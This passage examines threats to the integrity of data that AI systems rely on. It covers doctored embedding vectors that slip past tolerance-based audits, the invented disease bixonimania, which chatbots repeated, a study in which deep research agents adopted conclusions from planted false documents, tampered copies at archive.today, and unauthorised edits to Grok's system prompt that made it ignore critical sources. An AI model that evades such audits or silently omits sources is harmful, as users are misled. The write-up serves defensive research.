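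That headline figure depends on using 8-bit arithmetic, which an operator can often avoid. Embedding the Wikipedia collection on the Raspberry Pi with MiniLM took 42 seconds in 8-bit arithmetic and 73 seconds at full precision. With full precision on both sides, honest results differ so little that the checker can use a tolerance close to the one in the top row. Exposure there was at most 5.5 per cent in any collection, and at most 1.2 per cent excluding cases where the rival was an exact copy of the right document. These figures are idealised, since a working system would need some slack. Still, half a minute of extra computing removes most of the exposure if the operator also sets a tight tolerance. At 0.999, which an engineer might well choose by instinct, up to a quarter of the SQuAD queries remain exposed.

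The percentages look worse than they are for two other reasons. They cover only queries for which the right passage originally ranked first, about 78 per cent of the SQuAD questions with BGE-M3 and 70 per cent with MiniLM. They also count each query separately, so a single doctored pack might not capture all of them.

### What happened to the answers

The device in these experiments gives its language model three passages, so the model may still receive the right one when it loses first place, and the answer can still be correct. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis therefore also measured answers, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the Raspberry Pi. For each of 100 answerable questions, they added the same short editorial note saying that the collection did not contain the requested information. They gave the note a vector that stayed within the checker's tolerance and, where possible, brought the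 note into the top three.

Without the attack, the model answered 75 of the 100 questions correctly. Under the loose tolerance of 0.904, the note reached the model for 94 questions and correct answers fell to 39. Refusals rose from 13 to 50, while wrong answers stayed at about a dozen. The attack made the assistant withhold information it had but hardly ever made it state something false.

With a tolerance of 0.999, the note got through for only two questions, and the model still answered 74 correctly. An off-topic note starts much further from the question than a close rival, and 2.56 degrees is too little to bring it near. A rival on the same subject, such as the dry-rice passage, could still get through at this tolerance. The experiment used only the off-topic note, so it does not measure how often an on-topic rival would lead the model to a false answer.

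### Compressed collections

Large collections are also harder to audit because many databases compress their vectors to save memory. One common method, product quantisation, cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook, a fixed list of typical pieces. The database stores these numbers, and the vector it rebuilds from them can differ greatly from the original. An audit has to allow for that error, or it will reject unaltered data.

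Feretzakis and Papaspyridis built such an index of 57,638 financial documents with FAISS, a widely used search library. The largest error among unaltered vectors was 38 degrees. They randomly picked 60 queries for which the correct document ranked first. For each, they took an irrelevant document from outside the top ten and changed its codes to better match the query. All 60 altered vectors passed an audit that allowed errors of up to 38 degrees, and the irrelevant document came first for 15 of the 60 queries. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 37 per cent.

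Under the margin law, the same audit has an exposure of 100 per cent. The real attack did worse partly because the attacker could use only vectors that the codebook can represent and started from documents further down the ranking. A more skilful attacker might narrow the gap. The FAISS library worked as designed, since it is built to store and search vectors, not to audit them.

Milder compression exposed fewer queries. Across the collections and models, 2 to 15 per cent of queries were exposed with 8 bits per number, and 55 to 89 per cent with 4 bits.

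### An exact check and its cost

For compressed collections, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis close the gap by comparing codes instead of angles. The checker calculates a vector from the text, compresses it with the same codebook, and compares the resulting codes with the stored ones. Tiny rounding differences usually don't change a code, because each code covers a range of values. They matter only when a value falls almost exactly on the boundary between two codes. The checker identifies these borderline entries from its own calculation and accepts either code for them. Any other mismatch means rejection. Finally, the checker overwrites the stored codes with its own, so the publisher's choices don't affect later searches.

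The researchers tried this on a desktop computer, an Apple laptop and the Raspberry Pi. After they measured how wide the borderline zone needed to be, the check accepted every honest vector in their samples. It also caught all 60 altered entries in the FAISS index. However, the codebook must come from someone other than the party under inspection, because a rigged codebook could make false codes look correct.

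A checker that overwrites everything without the comparison would produce the same search results, but it would repair a doctored pack without anyone learning that a publisher had doctored it.

The drawback is that the device must do the embedding work that the pack was meant to avoid. When the Raspberry Pi checked eight passages a second while its language model was writing, the model slowed by 23 to 31 per cent. Recalculating at full speed slowed it by 64 to 74 per cent, so the job is best done when nobody is asking questions. An Apple laptop using MiniLM processed the 57,638 financial documents in under five minutes.

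These timings also weaken the case for shipping vectors. The 29 minutes in the first study came from BGE-M3, the larger embedding model. With MiniLM, the same board can embed roughly the same text in about a minute, discard the publisher's vectors and need no tolerance. Search may be somewhat worse, since MiniLM ranked the right text first less often, but the switch looks worthwhile for a small collection that changes once a month.

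An exact check confirms that the vectors match the text, but reviewers still have to check the text itself. The researchers tried to automate some of that review with a model meant to detect when one statement contradicts another. It did far worse than chance at detecting passages in which someone had changed a single fact, because it classified near-copies as agreeing. Requiring several editors to sign changes was more dependable. Together with the other update checks, this requirement stopped all 12 attacks that tried to break the update rules.

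The study used two embedding models, one small board and one local language model, with English text and synthetic doctored updates. It did not cover attackers who alter text and vectors together, or the extra search structures that large databases often add. The margin law is geometric and will hold elsewhere, but the percentages will differ between collections, so the researchers advise operators to measure their own.

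### What products and researchers offer

This attack is not yet the main worry for commercial retrieval products. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI as it stood on 22 May 2026. All four can link an answer to the documents behind it, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the collection, so a customer can't use the product to prove that a stored document is the one its publisher issued. The links are also weaker evidence than they appear, since the model generates the citations and nothing makes them tamper-evident. Ansari still rates this kind of logging "currently deployable", because the rating scale measures whether a basic version is on sale. Customers also have access controls and audit logs, but these depend on the vendor's own record-keeping.

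Research has concentrated on other parts of the problem. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works published up to April 2026 by the point in the pipeline where each mainly acts. Of 64 works on attacks, 42 cover attacks that begin by planting bad content in the collection. Of 56 works on defences, only four mainly protect the collection, and most of the rest act once retrieval is under way or guard private data. Two of the four trace a bad answer back to the passage that caused it, after the harm is done. The other two, *D-RAG* and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, deal with provenance.

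The imbalance is probably real, but the ratio of 42 to four is a rough measure of it. The surveyors chose 132 of their works from 552 that met the criteria, and they searched only for papers that mention both retrieval and security. Such a search would miss decades of work on signing software updates, the source of most of the protections in Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's pack. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, reach a similar view and list retrieval that preserves provenance among the open problems. They recommend guarding against insiders with separation of duties, audit logs and approval procedures, all of which long predate language models.

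One recent proposal, VectorPin, signs each vector together with its source text and the name of the embedding model. The signature would reveal any later change. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that it gives no protection if the signer chose a false vector.

### Official advice on signing AI data

On 22 May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on protecting the data AI systems use. CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

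NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises organisations to sign the original version of their data and to have whoever makes a later change sign that change. This is stricter than signing everything with one company key on a server, because each change can be traced to an individual. The guidance also recommends an append-only, signed ledger of changes, so that nobody can manipulate data without leaving a trace. It recommends that curators certify, as far as they are able, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

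The guidance describes two attacks, and signing helps against only one of them. Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the pictures there. In one case, about $60 would be enough to do this effectively. Hashes defeat this attack because a replaced picture no longer matches its hash. The other attack is to vandalise Wikipedia pages just before a scheduled snapshot. The agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could corrupt up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. A signature on the snapshot would cover the vandalised text too, so the agencies suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them.

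The advice on signatures refers to data used in training and other processes that change a model's parameters. A retrieval collection doesn't change them, so a reader who followed the wording closely might sign the training data but not the collection. The recommendations on hashes and provenance are broader and would cover both.

In March 2026 agencies from eight countries, now including Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, issued related guidance on AI supply chains, expanding an earlier Australian publication. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the edition from New Zealand's cyber security centre, is more explicit about the limits of signing. It warns that hashes and signatures only check data against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. It says that fuller records, which would show every change since a dataset's creation, are still being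 developed.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) has a new section on quarantine and testing. It advises organisations to hold outside data on an isolated system and scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks before letting it in. A scan of the text would find nothing wrong with the dry-rice passage, so the test would have to recalculate the vector to catch that attack.

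## An invented disease with an invented author

Signing a file does little good if the person named on it does not exist. In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented a skin condition called bixonimania and published research on it under the name of a fictional scientist. Within weeks chatbots were describing the condition to users, and that November a peer-reviewed medical journal referred to it as a real condition.

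### Two papers with the warning inside

Osmanovic Thunström teaches students in medicine and psychology, and she wanted a clear example of how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she described inventing a university and a researcher because both rank highly as sources of information, and putting the disease's name in blogs so that it would appear in several places. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before peer review.

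The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "the lying loser". Neither his employer, Asteria Horizon University, nor its city exists. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), spells the university's name in two ways and credits funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". In the acknowledgements, the team thanked a professor for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise.

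Only someone who reads the whole paper is sure to see the warnings, though most retellings describe them as impossible to miss. The plainest one, "this entire paper is made up", comes in the results section, just after a claim of 92 per cent accuracy. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" in its description of the study design. Neither abstract contains a plain warning, and many readers read only the abstract.

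A specialist could still have recognized the second paper as fake from its abstract. The abstract gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red light. It also mentions skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has only types I to VI.

### What the chatbots answered

The journal Nature collected several chatbot answers about bixonimania from April 2024, which Smithsonian magazine repeats. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. On 27 April, the AI search engine Perplexity gave a prevalence for the disease, according to Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, a guest article on the website of Vienna's medical university. The Argentine newspaper La Nación (2026) reports the figure as one person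 in 90,000.

The same figure is in the abstract of the first preprint, which had gone online the day before. Perplexity may instead have found it in a Medium post from 16 March, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?". Either way, the figure almost certainly came from a web search rather than training, because developers need months to train and release a model. Any chatbot that described the disease before 26 April could have drawn only on the blog posts.

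Osmanovic Thunström mostly attributes the experiment's results to training. She points to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. Retrieval more likely explains the first answers, and if so, the error would be easier to remove.

When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled those out, mentioned long hours at a screen and said she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbots then suggested other pigmentation disorders and eventually bixonimania. In other tests, the question named the disease, which made it much easier for a chatbot to treat it as real.

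Newer versions were inconsistent. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT told Nature bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then described it as real when asked again a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. That may be true on average, but whether a user got the right answer still depended on when they asked.

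### How the disease entered a medical journal

On 27 November 2024 the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, which dermatologists call periorbital melanosis, or POM. The researchers, who work at a medical school in northern India, found that patients with darker circles spent more time at screens. In discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

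They added that further research on the mechanism was under way, though the preprint had only called for such research. The invented disease also seemed to explain a real correlation. The study had no control group and could not show that screens cause dark circles, but a reader might take a named disease with its own clinical trial as support for the idea.

Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly rely on AI for references they have not read. That may have happened here, though nobody has shown it. The authors could equally have found the preprint through an ordinary search and read only the abstract.

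Cureus retracted the study on 30 March 2026, after Nature had asked about it. According to the notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*), the study included three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the editors no longer have confidence in its accuracy or provenance. The notice doesn't identify the other two references. One may be a review of the concept of stress, which the study cited for an eyelid sign of thyroid disease. The authors disagree with the retraction. The notice makes no specific allegation about the data from the 250 patients, which may be sound, but an editor who finds that authors cited a paper they can't have read has some reason to question the rest of their work.

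Nature published its report on 7 April 2026. Three days later the preprint server replaced the second paper, which had been online for 23 months, with a notice titled *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), which gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server also took down the first paper.

### More authority at each step, and no new check

The server screened papers before posting them. Its record for Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024) shows it received the first paper on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The second paper took two days. Whatever the approval involved, it did not stop a paper with a fictional university and a confession in the results. The server labelled both papers as not peer-reviewed and disclaimed responsibility for their content, but none of the chatbot answers quoted above includes that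 label.

The table infers from what got through what each gatekeeper failed to check.

| Gatekeeper | What it had to go on | What it evidently did not check | What it added for the next reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint server | The full manuscript | Whether the university existed, or what the results section admitted | A permanent identifier and a place among real studies |
| Author details | A name, degrees and an affiliation, supplied by the author | Any outside record of the person | "MD PhD" at a university |
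| Chatbot | Web pages that matched the question | Whether anyone independent had described the disease | A fluent medical answer without the preprint label |
| Citing authors | The preprint's title and probably its abstract | The full text | A numbered reference in a clinical study |
| Journal's reviewers and editors | A manuscript with 13 references | Whether reference 4 described a real disease | The status of peer review |

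The Cureus study also went into PubMed Central, a free archive that the US National Library of Medicine runs at a government web address. A curator who approved that whole domain for a health chatbot would also have let in bixonimania. Editors in Gothenburg's experiment did not need to be careless for this to happen, because each could reasonably assume that someone had already checked.

Repeated reports are strong evidence only if the people repeating them have checked the claim themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a published report of a disease is nine times as likely to appear if the disease is real as if it is not. Three independent reports would multiply the odds that it is real by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. If the second and third copy the first, the odds rise only ninefold. Every report of bixonimania traced back to one team. A program that ranks documents by mentions or citations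 would have counted the copies as separate support. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the Cureus citation made the models more confident, although she did not measure this.

### What the experiment could not show

The team tried only a few prompts, so the results can't show how often a chatbot would have named the disease to an ordinary patient. The team also didn't include a control, such as a second invented disease with no web pages. Chatbots tend to accept the premise of a question, so some might have described that disease too. Gemini's mention of blue light and Perplexity's figure suggest that those two had found the planted text, but Copilot's remark about a rare and intriguing condition would fit almost any unfamiliar name.

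The invented word made the test easy to fail, because nobody else had written about bixonimania and a search for it returned only the team's pages. A false claim about conjunctivitis would have appeared among thousands of genuine ones. The result therefore applies most to rare diseases, new drugs and obscure people, for which only a handful of pages may exist.

The experiment also did harm. Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients beforehand to limit it, and sensibly chose a mild eyelid complaint. But the papers stayed online for almost two years, and a real study was retracted partly because of them.

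### A test with a control condition

A larger experiment in July 2026 filled several of these gaps. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed false documents to deep research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches on a question and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark, they chose one false conclusion, checked by hand that it was false, and had a language model write documents supporting it.

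The documents for a task all argued for the same conclusion but differed in their supposed source. Each task had 60 documents, covering three levels of institutional authority, with four formats and five institutions at each level. Of the 6,000 documents in all, 5,933 remained after revision and screening. A language model had also drawn up the list of institutions, so "high authority" described only how an institution was presented, not whether it had vouched for anything.

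Their measure is the false-conclusion adoption rate:

adoption rate = reports that endorse the false conclusion ÷ all valid completed reports

A report counts only if it presents the false conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentions, quotes or refutes it. A language model scored the reports, and its scores matched those of human judges on 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300.

Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three different language models. Without planted documents, none of the six combinations reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, they adopted it 54.7 per cent of the time on average. This comparison, which the bixonimania experiment lacked, shows that the documents caused the errors. Adding more documents made little difference. The average peaked at 61.0 per cent with three and fell to 58.3 per cent with five.

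They also ran most of the tests on Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. The standard setting used three documents formatted as research papers from high-authority institutions, so the same result appears in two rows below.

| Planted documents | Average of six open-source combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
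| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Among the open-source agents, format made more difference than institution. Moving from a paper to a social media post lowered adoption by 23.5 points, and moving from a high-authority to a low-authority institution lowered it by 14.8. The gap between high and medium authority was small, and it reversed in two of the six combinations. Blogs also had higher adoption than news articles, even though an editor has usually reviewed a news article but not a blog. The agents seem to have responded to how scholarly a text looked, which anyone can imitate for free.

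Gemini was much more sceptical of low-authority institutions, at 8 per cent. This figure is hard to compare directly because the researchers couldn't insert documents into Google's search results and supplied them as local files instead. An agent may reasonably give extra weight to files its user provided.

Other research supports the same conclusion about style. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health, which covered 20 language models and 3.4 million prompts. In that study, existing safety filters could not reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones when both were written in familiar clinical language.

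Timing had the largest effect. When the false documents arrived at the start of the research, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted the conclusion. The rate was 44.2 per cent when they arrived midway and 85.5 per cent when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that meets a false claim early may later find something that contradicts it. Position in the search results hardly mattered, so moving a dubious source down the list would have given little protection.

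Before the experiment, five language models each classified all 5,933 documents as misleading. Three of these models later drove the agents. They could therefore recognise the documents as false when checking was their only task, but still adopted the conclusions while working on something else. The researchers had revised or discarded any document that a checker took for real, so this doesn't show how many false papers such a check would catch in general.

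Two defences helped, but not enough. The first was an instruction to treat everything retrieved as unverified until a primary or independent source confirmed it. With DeerFlow, this cut adoption from 60–76 per cent to 37–57 per cent, depending on the language model. The second was an agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, which brought the rate to 20–58 per cent. With both defences, the rate was 15–62 per cent. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection as the original one, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

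These rates apply when the search results already include a false document, which would happen far less often on the open web. They are a better guide for a curated collection, since a false paper that gets in will turn up whenever someone asks about its subject.

### Checking who the author is

Journalists have had the same trouble with invented people. In May 2025 the American magazine Wired published an article about couples who marry inside video games, credited to a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard. It quoted a Chicago wedding officiant who supposedly specialised in online ceremonies. Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, could find no trace of the officiant, and in August Wired admitted that the article was fabricated. Business Insider and other outlets also removed Blanchard's work.

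Wired's editors became suspicious because the writer could not supply the details that the payments system required. They then ran the text through two AI detectors, and both judged it to be human writing. The payment requirements had done more to expose the fraud than the editing did. Another editor caught Blanchard sooner by looking up the town in a proposed article and finding that it did not exist. The same kind of search would have shown that Asteria Horizon University did not exist either.

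Academic publishers have proposed stricter identity checks for authors. A journal or preprint server could require an email address at a recognised institution, or an employer-confirmed record in ORCID, a registry that gives researchers personal identifiers. An ORCID record without that confirmation proves little, because researchers register themselves. An email address is better evidence, but only if someone keeps a list of genuine institutions, since anybody can buy a domain name for an imaginary university.

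Cureus retracted a case report in January 2024 after two people complained that they had been added as authors without their knowledge, according to Aljuaid, Iskandar and colleagues (2024), in *Retraction*. The journal could not verify the other authors' identities. A message to each listed author, at an address the journal had found itself, would probably have revealed the problem before publication.

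A rule requiring an institutional email address would exclude honest authors who don't have one, such as retired scientists, independent scholars, researchers between jobs, and doctors at small hospitals that don't provide email accounts. Suppose a server receives 10,000 papers a year, 100 of them from invented authors, and 8 per cent of the honest authors have no institutional address. A strict email rule that stopped 80 of the fakes would also turn away 792 honest papers, about ten for each fake. These figures are invented, but honest authors will outnumber fake ones on any serious server, so even a small share of them can be a large number. A fairer rule would also let people prove who they are with, for example, an identity document or a colleague who vouches for them, but checking these takes staff time, which free preprint servers have little of.

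Identity checks would also have missed the Cureus study, which did the most for bixonimania's standing. The study listed a real medical school as its authors' address, and nothing in the retraction notice casts doubt on their identities. Osmanovic Thunström has a real university post and could have submitted the hoax under her own name. Of the five properties set out earlier, an identity check establishes origin and gives some indication of competence, but none of truth. Even genuine papers by well-qualified authors are sometimes withdrawn.

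Automated reference checks have a similar gap. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six reviews on mental health topics and invented 35 of the 176 works it cited. A program that looks up each reference would catch those 35. It would have passed reference 4 in the Cureus study, because the preprint existed under the title and authors given. An editor had to open the preprint and read to the second paragraph of the study design, where the fifty made-up individuals first appear, to catch the problem.

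## Insiders who altered the record: archive.today and Grok

The inventors of bixonimania had to get their papers past a preprint server, but people who run a trusted service face no such check. In February 2026 Wikipedia editors discovered that archive.today, a website that stores copies of other web pages, had changed the text of some copies. A year earlier, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had found an instruction for it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. As far as anyone knows, no outsider broke into either service.

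### An archive behind 695,000 citations

Web pages often change or vanish after they are cited, so a Wikipedia citation can include a second link to a stored copy. Once the original is gone, that copy may be all a reader can check. The site archive.today has made such copies on request since 2012 and held about 500 million by 2021. English Wikipedia linked to it more than 695,000 times, on around 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

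Fact-checkers also rely on archive.today. In a University of Amsterdam study of 1,991 fact-checks about the war in Ukraine, 44 per cent of the links to archived pages went to archive.today, ahead of the unrelated and better-known Internet Archive. AI systems read it too, partly because its copies often bypass paywalls. In 2025 the journalist Henk van Ess documented ChatGPT retrieving a full Economist article through archive.today and writing an analysis based on it. An altered copy could reach a chatbot's answer the same way, or through a Wikipedia article that relied on it.

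The owner of archive.today is anonymous. In October 2025 the FBI subpoenaed the site's domain registrar to identify whoever runs it, and heise online reported the following February that this had not yet worked.

### How a feud exposed the altered copies

In 2023 Jani Patokallio, a Finnish blogger, published research into the ownership of archive.today. In January 2026 the site began using its visitors' browsers to attack his blog. A script on the page that asks visitors to prove they are human made each browser request a page from the blog every 300 milliseconds, according to heise online's *Archive.today*. This was a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, which floods a site with requests from many computers at once. The operator of archive.today told a security researcher that the aim was to raise Patokallio's hosting costs "slightly", but the attack did not raise them because he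 paid a flat fee.

Wikipedia was linking to archive.today, which was using visitors' computers to attack a blog, and on 7 February its editors opened a formal discussion about the links. More than 200 editors took part, Mitchsavl reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an article for the volunteers' newspaper. The main argument for keeping the links was that many sources survived nowhere else. Some editors suggested fetching the copies, removing the scripts and hosting the result on Wikipedia's own platform. This would have protected readers' computers, but it would not have helped if the text of the copies had been altered.

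On 18 February editors found evidence that some of archive.today's copies had been altered. In some, Patokallio's name had replaced "Nora", an alias the operator had apparently used. The name seems to have belonged to a real person who had once asked the archive to take something down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*, the swap made it look as if Patokallio had written comments on one blog post. Another altered copy was of a 2012 article that, judging by its web address, blamed Jews for the destruction of Iraq.

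The operator soon changed the name back, but someone had already saved the altered page with megalodon.jp, a Japanese archive, in a copy dated 19 February. Another editor saved a page of Google results showing that "Nora" had returned, using a third service, Ghostarchive. Both copies appear in *The Disintegration Loops* (2026), an article by WS-DL, a web-archiving research group at Old Dominion University in Virginia. The group calls this the first known case of a major web archive "purposefully and maliciously altering its contents". Without the outside copies, editors would have had only their memory of the altered page, because the page now looked normal.

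### The ban and the links that remain

The discussion closed on 20 February. TechRadar's *Wikipedia blacklists Archive.today after alleged DDoS attack* quotes the closing statement, which cited a "strong consensus" against directing readers to a site that hijacks their computers. The statement also described the archive as unreliable because of the altered pages. Editors were to stop adding links to archive.today and replace the old ones.

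In the comments on Mitchsavl's report, one editor complained that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the news of the tampering. The dates in the report imply a gap of at least a day, and the discussion had already run for almost two weeks. The editor also asked how anyone could conclude from a single unusual episode that the operator would tamper again. Others pointed to the site's record. Wikipedia had banned it once before, in 2013, after its owner used an unapproved bot to insert links, and had let it back in 2016.

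A Tom's Hardware reader defended the archive by guessing that 99.999999 per cent of its pages are authentic. That would leave five altered pages among 500 million, and the guess may not be far off. But the operator alters pages in which he or she has some personal interest, and a reader usually can't tell which those are. A stored article about the archive's critics now needs a second source, though one about sparrows is probably as reliable as it ever was.

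Replacing the links is slow. An editor can restore the link to the original page if it is still online, find a copy in another archive, or cite a source that needs no archive, such as a printed newspaper. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that 15 per cent of the links were irreplaceable, which comes to about 104,000.

Most of what is known about the following months comes from Patokallio, a party to the dispute. In Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday*, he writes that the attack on his blog ended in early June, and that around 11 June archive.today began redirecting visitors from Wikipedia to the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper. An anonymous user then threatened to delete every page that Wikipedia linked to. On 15 June Wikipedia put the archive on its global blacklist, which an administrator had earlier declined to do because too many language editions used the site. The blacklist prevents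 anyone from saving new links to the archive, and Wikipedia also changed its citation templates to hide existing ones.

Readers can therefore no longer see most of the links, but hiding a link doesn't provide a new archived copy. It is unclear how many of the 695,000 citations editors have since repaired.

### Why the archive cannot vouch for itself

For each saved page, archive.today keeps a working replica and a screenshot, and shows the date of capture. The operator controls all three, so their agreement shows only that the operator has been consistent. A digital signature would not help, because the operator would hold the key. Secrecy also removes other things that might restrain the operator, such as colleagues who could object, a board that could dismiss someone, and an address where an injured person could send a lawyer's letter.

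A published fingerprint, or hash, would help if someone other than the archive's operator kept it. When a Wikipedia editor cites a stored page, software could calculate the page's hash and put it in the citation. Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so the operator could not quietly change the hash later. A reader's software would recalculate the hash and warn of any difference. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for all 695,000 links would take up about 22 megabytes.

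A hash check would work only if the archive served exactly the same file every time, but archives add toolbars and adjust the layout. Many archives store the server's original response in a standard format called WARC, which could be hashed instead, but archive.today rewrites pages as it saves them and does not use WARC. A hash would have shown that the page had changed, but not that "Patokallio" used to be "Nora". If the operator had altered the page before anyone calculated the hash, the check would have passed.

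An independent copy covers those last two gaps if the second archive took it from the original website. A copy of archive.today's copy only preserves what archive.today was showing that day. Editors needed that in February, but such a copy can't establish what a blogger wrote in 2012. Copies of copies also deteriorate. In WS-DL's browser, megalodon.jp displayed the altered page so small that the researcher had to search the page's code to find the name. Software can't just compare hashes between archives, because two unaltered captures of the same page will differ in their advertisements and formatting, so a person or a program that ignores those differences has to compare the text.

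Independent copies are becoming scarcer, partly because of AI. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories, according to a Nieman Lab count reported in June 2026 on Techdirt's *wayback machine* page. Large publishers began limiting access because they feared AI companies would take their articles from the archive as training data. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist who studies web archives, called the archivists "collateral damage" (quoted in The Signpost, 2026). When a newspaper blocks the main independent archive, the only record of what it published may be its own or one held by a less scrupulous archive.

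### Grok's instruction to ignore sources

On 23 February 2025, an X user published a line from Grok's system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to the post, which the Latin Times reproduced, the line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

The line told Grok to leave out newspaper articles about Musk's false claims because of their conclusion, regardless of their reliability. Every article stayed online, unchanged and under its author's name. A user who asked who spreads misinformation on X could have received an answer that linked to several genuine sources and quoted them accurately, with no sign that Grok had left others out. The omission would have happened at retrieval, which the user cannot inspect.

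Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the change the same day. He wrote on X that an employee had made it because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reported. In another post he added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. He called the change "obviously not in line with our values", according to The Decoder (2025), and said xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

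Babuschkin conveniently blamed a newcomer from a competitor, but the more damaging part of his account is that one employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's agreement. He also wrote, in a post that The Independent quoted, that xAI deliberately left its system prompts readable so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. That is a fair point in xAI's favour, because a company that hid its prompts might have kept the line for months.

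### The second change and xAI's promises

Less than three months later it happened again. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok inserted remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on X, including replies to unrelated questions.

In a statement that Neowin reproduced, xAI wrote that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's response bot at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change included an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, but did not disclose who was responsible. The company later blamed the same change for a Grok answer that cast doubt on whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews.

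xAI restored the earlier prompt and, according to the text of the statement in VentureBeat, promised three things:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change;
- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- to set up a team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

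It is unclear whether all three measures still operate in late 2026. Outsiders can check only the first, by looking at GitHub, and even an up-to-date page there would not prove that Grok is running the published prompt. To test that, someone would have to get the live chatbot to reveal its prompt and compare the two, which is roughly how users catch such changes anyway. A small difference would be inconclusive, because a model can misquote its own instructions. The reviews and the monitoring team are inside the company, so the public would mostly learn about them when they failed.

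### Controls, habits and luck

| | archive.today, February 2026 | Grok, February 2025 | Grok, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A name in stored copies of web pages | The rule for which search results to use | An instruction to give a set response on a political topic |
| Who could see it | Anyone who opened the page, but only someone who knew the earlier text could tell | Anyone who got Grok to show its prompt | Anyone who read Grok's replies |
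| How long it lasted | Start unknown; reversed within days of discovery | Start unknown; reversed once users reported it | Several hours |
| Who raised the alarm | Wikipedia editors already investigating the site | A curious user | Users in general |
| Company's or operator's explanation | None that accounts for the altered name | A well-meaning employee | An unnamed person who got around the review |

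Editors caught the alteration at archive.today mostly by luck. They were examining the site closely because of the attack on Patokallio's blog, and the altered name was that of the man they were discussing. If the operator had changed a date or a casualty figure in an unrelated article, probably nobody would have noticed.

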